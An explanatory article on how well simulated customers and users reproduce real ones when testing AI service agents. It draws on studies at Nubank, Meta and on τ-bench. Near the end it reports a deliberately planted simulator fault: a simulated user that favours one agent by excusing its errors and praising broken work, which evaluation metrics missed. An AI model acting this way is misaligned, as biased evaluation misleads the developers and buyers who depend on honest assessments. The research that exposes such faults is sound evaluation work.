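Before the test, software extracts from the original conversation what the customer wanted, how she answered the agent's questions, and her tone. During the test, the language model answers a question only if the answer is in this material. It raises her requests one at a time, keeps her wording where it still makes sense, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Once it has raised everything, it ends the conversation. It receives only the messages a customer would see, not the agent's instructions or searches.

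If the new agent asks for a date of birth that the customer never gave, the simulated customer does not invent one. If personal details are redacted in the log, testers supply fake ones that work in the test, such as an order number the agent can look up.

The main rule is that the simulated customer must make every request from the original conversation and no others. Luo and Gao prioritized this over sounding natural, because an agent could otherwise fail at a request the original customer never made. But if a customer asked a second question only because the old agent's answer was confusing, the simulated customer will ask it again even after a clear answer. SWE-WhatIf partly avoids this problem by attaching conditions to requests.

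Testers can also write the goal and character by hand, which lets them simulate customers who are rare in the logs, such as spammers, anxious people or someone trying to get into another person's account.

### Checking the simulator and the grader

Luo and Gao test the simulated customer itself, because it is used to measure the agent. It has to keep to the original requests, match the customer's manner and facts, write understandable messages without leaking its instructions, and give stable results. To check stability, they run the same agent repeatedly. Its success rate should stay about the same, since the agent hasn't changed.

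A stable simulator can still be wrong in the same way every time. One whose customers are always too patient would pass the stability test and make every agent look better than it is. Luo and Gao publish no results for their simulator and say that their internal evidence does not show that the simulator behaves like real customers.

They do publish results for the language models that grade the conversations, which can distort a test just as much. If a share $p$ of conversations truly fail, the grader is expected to report a failure rate of

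$$y = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p,$$

where TPR is the share of failures it catches and FPR the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. Take a grader that catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of good conversations. If one agent fails 30% of the time and another 20%, it will report 35% and 30%, so half the difference disappears.

Meta's graders had been in use for more than a year when the company first audited them this way on live traffic. For failures caused by the agent's own limits, the graders' true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate was −0.022, no better than chance. It later rose to 0.550 after changes to the graders, the guidelines and the training of human reviewers. With the original graders, test results for these failures would have been useless even if the simulated customer had been perfect.

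### Four versions of a bank's agent

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. They studied four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, all already used with the bank's customers. They used half of 8,000 real conversations to set up the simulator and kept the other half, 1,000 per version, for the comparison.

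The simulator, Snowglobe, comes from Guardrails AI, where two of the paper's 16 authors work. Snowglobe learns common requests and styles from the logs and generates customers to match, so a simulated customer does not correspond to one real person. It returns made-up results for the agent's tool calls, so a test cannot cancel a real card. The team generated 250 conversations per version.

A language model then graded each conversation on five points: reissuing cards, verifying what the customer had entered, checking delivery data, keeping replies concise and resolving the case concisely. The table shows the average failure rate across the five. The simple simulator is a language model that Alcobaça and colleagues told to play a Nubank customer, without Snowglobe's planning.

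| Customers | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.408 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.297 |
| Snowglobe | 0.331 | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.303 |
| Simple simulator | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.379 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. It put five of the six pairs in the right order, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. With only four versions, a random order would do at least this well one time in six.

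Snowglobe was less accurate about the size of the changes. From version 1 to version 2, the real failure rate rose by 0.029, while the simulated rate rose by 0.225, almost eight times as much. From version 1 to version 3, the real rate fell by 0.045, while the simulated rate hardly changed.

The simple simulator ranked version 4 last, although that version performed best with real customers. This may be because the simulated customer's prompt included the agent's tools and product requirements, which no real customer would know and which Luo and Gao's rules would forbid. Alcobaça and colleagues did not test whether this caused the error.

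The team also checked in three ways how realistic the conversations were. The largest difference was in length. Real customers typically wrote 19 words in three messages, while Snowglobe's simulated customers wrote 111 words in six. About a quarter of real customers sent a single message, and about a quarter of the simulated ones reached the eight-message limit.

In the second check, software compared the overall content of the conversations. Snowglobe's conversations were closer to the real card-delivery conversations than real conversations on other topics were. This test is easy to pass because it requires little more than talking about bank cards.

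Finally, seven of the bank's experts read 100 conversations with version 4, half of them simulated, without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

### What happened to changes that passed

Nubank uses the simulator only to decide which changes to try on customers. Before each round, the team states what a change should improve and how large the improvement must be. It then runs the current agent and the changed one with the same simulator settings. A change that passes goes to a live test, in which some customers get the new version and others get the old one.

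The card-delivery agent's successor handles more kinds of request, and the team used this method while developing it to reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. Of the five versions tested in simulation, the last had the lowest rate of these transfers, 16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the first. If each version had 250 conversations, as in the earlier comparison, this difference could be due to chance.

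In the live test, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a person was 4.90 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old card-delivery agent. Its customer satisfaction score (the share of people who would recommend the service minus the share who would not) was 36.69 points higher. Both gains are large, but the old agent was a narrower product, and the test did not compare screened and unscreened versions of the new one, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from simulation.

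The team then looked for a model to replace the one in the new agent. It tried 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulation, this model failed to look up the status of a request properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team revised the new model's prompt to reduce these failures before any customer saw them.

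In the live test, the share of sessions in which customers did not ask for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, while satisfaction did not change significantly. This test is better evidence for the method because the product stayed the same and mainly the model changed. But neither live test included a candidate that the simulator had rejected, so Nubank cannot tell how many of the rejected changes were good.

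### Sounding human

A simulated customer can be accurate in three senses. It can sound human, agents can succeed with it as often as they do with real customers, or tests that use it can rank competing agents in the right order. A company needs the correct ranking to choose between two versions of an agent, and the correct success rate to estimate how many customers will get help.

Most of the evidence on whether simulated users sound human shows that they are too cooperative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for the 165 tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. Each person received written instructions, such as which flight to book, and played the customer. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.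 GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite language | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also disclose too much too early. A person might start by saying that she needs help with a return, but a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and order date at once. In the most extreme case that Zhou, Sun and colleagues report, a model trained specifically to imitate users gave 4.8 details, such as order numbers, per message, while people gave 2.6. An agent that is bad at asking for missing information would have little trouble with such a customer. The researchers counted these details with word lists and text patterns, so the rates are approximate.

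Simulated users show similar habits in other kinds of task. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,124 human and 1,856 simulated conversations about planning trips and meals, choosing presents, and learning a skill. People tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing presents.

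In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that simulated users disclosed details earlier than real users did when working on apps and other digital products. One real user asked for a house-hunting site and only later mentioned its name, its server software and where to host it. The simulated version gave all these details in its first answer. Simulated users could also be too helpful. When one model played the user, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. One simulated user told the agent which line of a program to fix, although the person it represented had only described what was going wrong.

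### Reproducing success rates

Agents should succeed more often with customers who are easier to deal with. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer gave success rates above the human figure. The four models trained to imitate users gave lower rates, but the researchers attribute this to the models' failure to follow the task instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

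In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, and at the easiest it had succeeded in all five. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each. The researchers measured the average gap between human and simulated results as

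$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations.

For Americans, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated customers, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of people. At the level where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

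Part of the error at the hardest level probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a 20% success rate with simulated customers has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at that level were not impossible. The choice of tasks does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the success rate on tasks picked for an average result has no similar reason to fall much when they are run again.

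The agent's task success rate also varied between groups of people. It was 50.6% for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, so the simulation could not have revealed this difference.

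People's results also vary. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had three separate groups of people do each task and found an average gap of 8.1 points between groups, using almost the same measure. GPT-4o had the smallest gap of any simulator, at 9.6 points, close to the variation among people, but it was one of the worst at matching people's style. GPT-5.1 matched people's reactions to problems best of the models in the main comparison, but had a gap of 17.2 points.

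This makes it hard to fix a simulator by making it sound more human. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic prompt for GPT-5 mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues did reduce the gap for some of the groups that the simulator had represented worst, using a prompt that limited politeness.

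The human users in both studies were role-playing. A volunteer may misread her instructions and return the wrong item, a mistake that someone with a real order is less likely to make. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Role-playing may explain some of that difference.

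τ-bench's measure of success also often differs from people's judgments. Software checks whether the final database matches the expected one, but people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Using simulated customers as judges does not solve this, because GPT-5.1, as a simulated customer, rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale.

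### Ranking agents correctly

Errors in agents' success rates don't always change how the agents rank. If a simulated customer adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. But if it volunteers all its information, it helps an agent that asks poor questions more than one that asks good ones, which can change the ranking. Testing for this requires several agents, and few studies have used more than one.

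| Study | Sounding human | Success rates | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with one agent | No |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with one main agent | No |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | Yes | Failure rates on five points | Four versions of one agent |
| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues | Yes | No | Nine agents |

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. They ranked nine agents by how simulated users reacted to the agents' work, then compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 separate sessions per agent. All three scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

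| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Similarity to users as a group | Fidelity to the individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| User profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the most realistic, just as the most realistic simulated drivers did not always react best. SimulatorArena put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator, but this difference is too small to show which simulator is better. The same language model interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its mistakes could make their rankings of the agents agree more than they should.

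### Planting faults to test the metrics

To test whether existing metrics can detect a bad simulator, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into theirs. They replayed the same session with the same agent twice, once with the normal simulator and once with a faulty one. Some faulty simulators pursued a different goal or dropped requirements. Others approved broken work, stopped too early or stated all their requirements in the first two messages.

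The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one metric in a set gave the faulty version a reliably lower score. The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together sets each detected six faults, and the set from a third toolkit, VISTA, detected five. All three sets missed a simulated user who favoured one agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving it warmer feedback.

This favouritism shifted agents' scores and ranks. Agreement with the reference ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, fell by 0.04. This is a small change on average, since swapping two adjacent agents in a ranking of nine changes τ by about 0.06. The favouritism could still matter to a company thinking of buying the favoured agent.

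The metrics probably missed the bias because they mostly score conversations separately. A warm reply to one agent looks normal unless someone compares it with the reply another agent got for similar work. In one case without any planted fault, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

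Some metrics gave high scores to faulty simulated users. VISTA's scores were almost always higher for groups of simulated users that approved broken work. In one session, the real user chose alternate history as the subject of a video channel, but the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The relevant metrics from VISTA and SWE-Together still gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the original goal.

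Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new set of metrics that detected all ten faults. They also chose the faults, and counted a fault as detected if any one of the many metrics reacted, so the set may do less well on faults that someone else invents. Its scores for group behaviour improved when simulated users stopped too early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people did.

The new metrics were also much better at comparing large groups of conversations than at judging single ones. A cut-off that let through 5% of conversations with faults affecting an individual user's goals, requirements or manner also rejected 90% of conversations from the normal simulator. A developer could use the metrics to choose between simulators, but not to pick out the few conversations that went wrong.

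For claims about real users, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer should report it.
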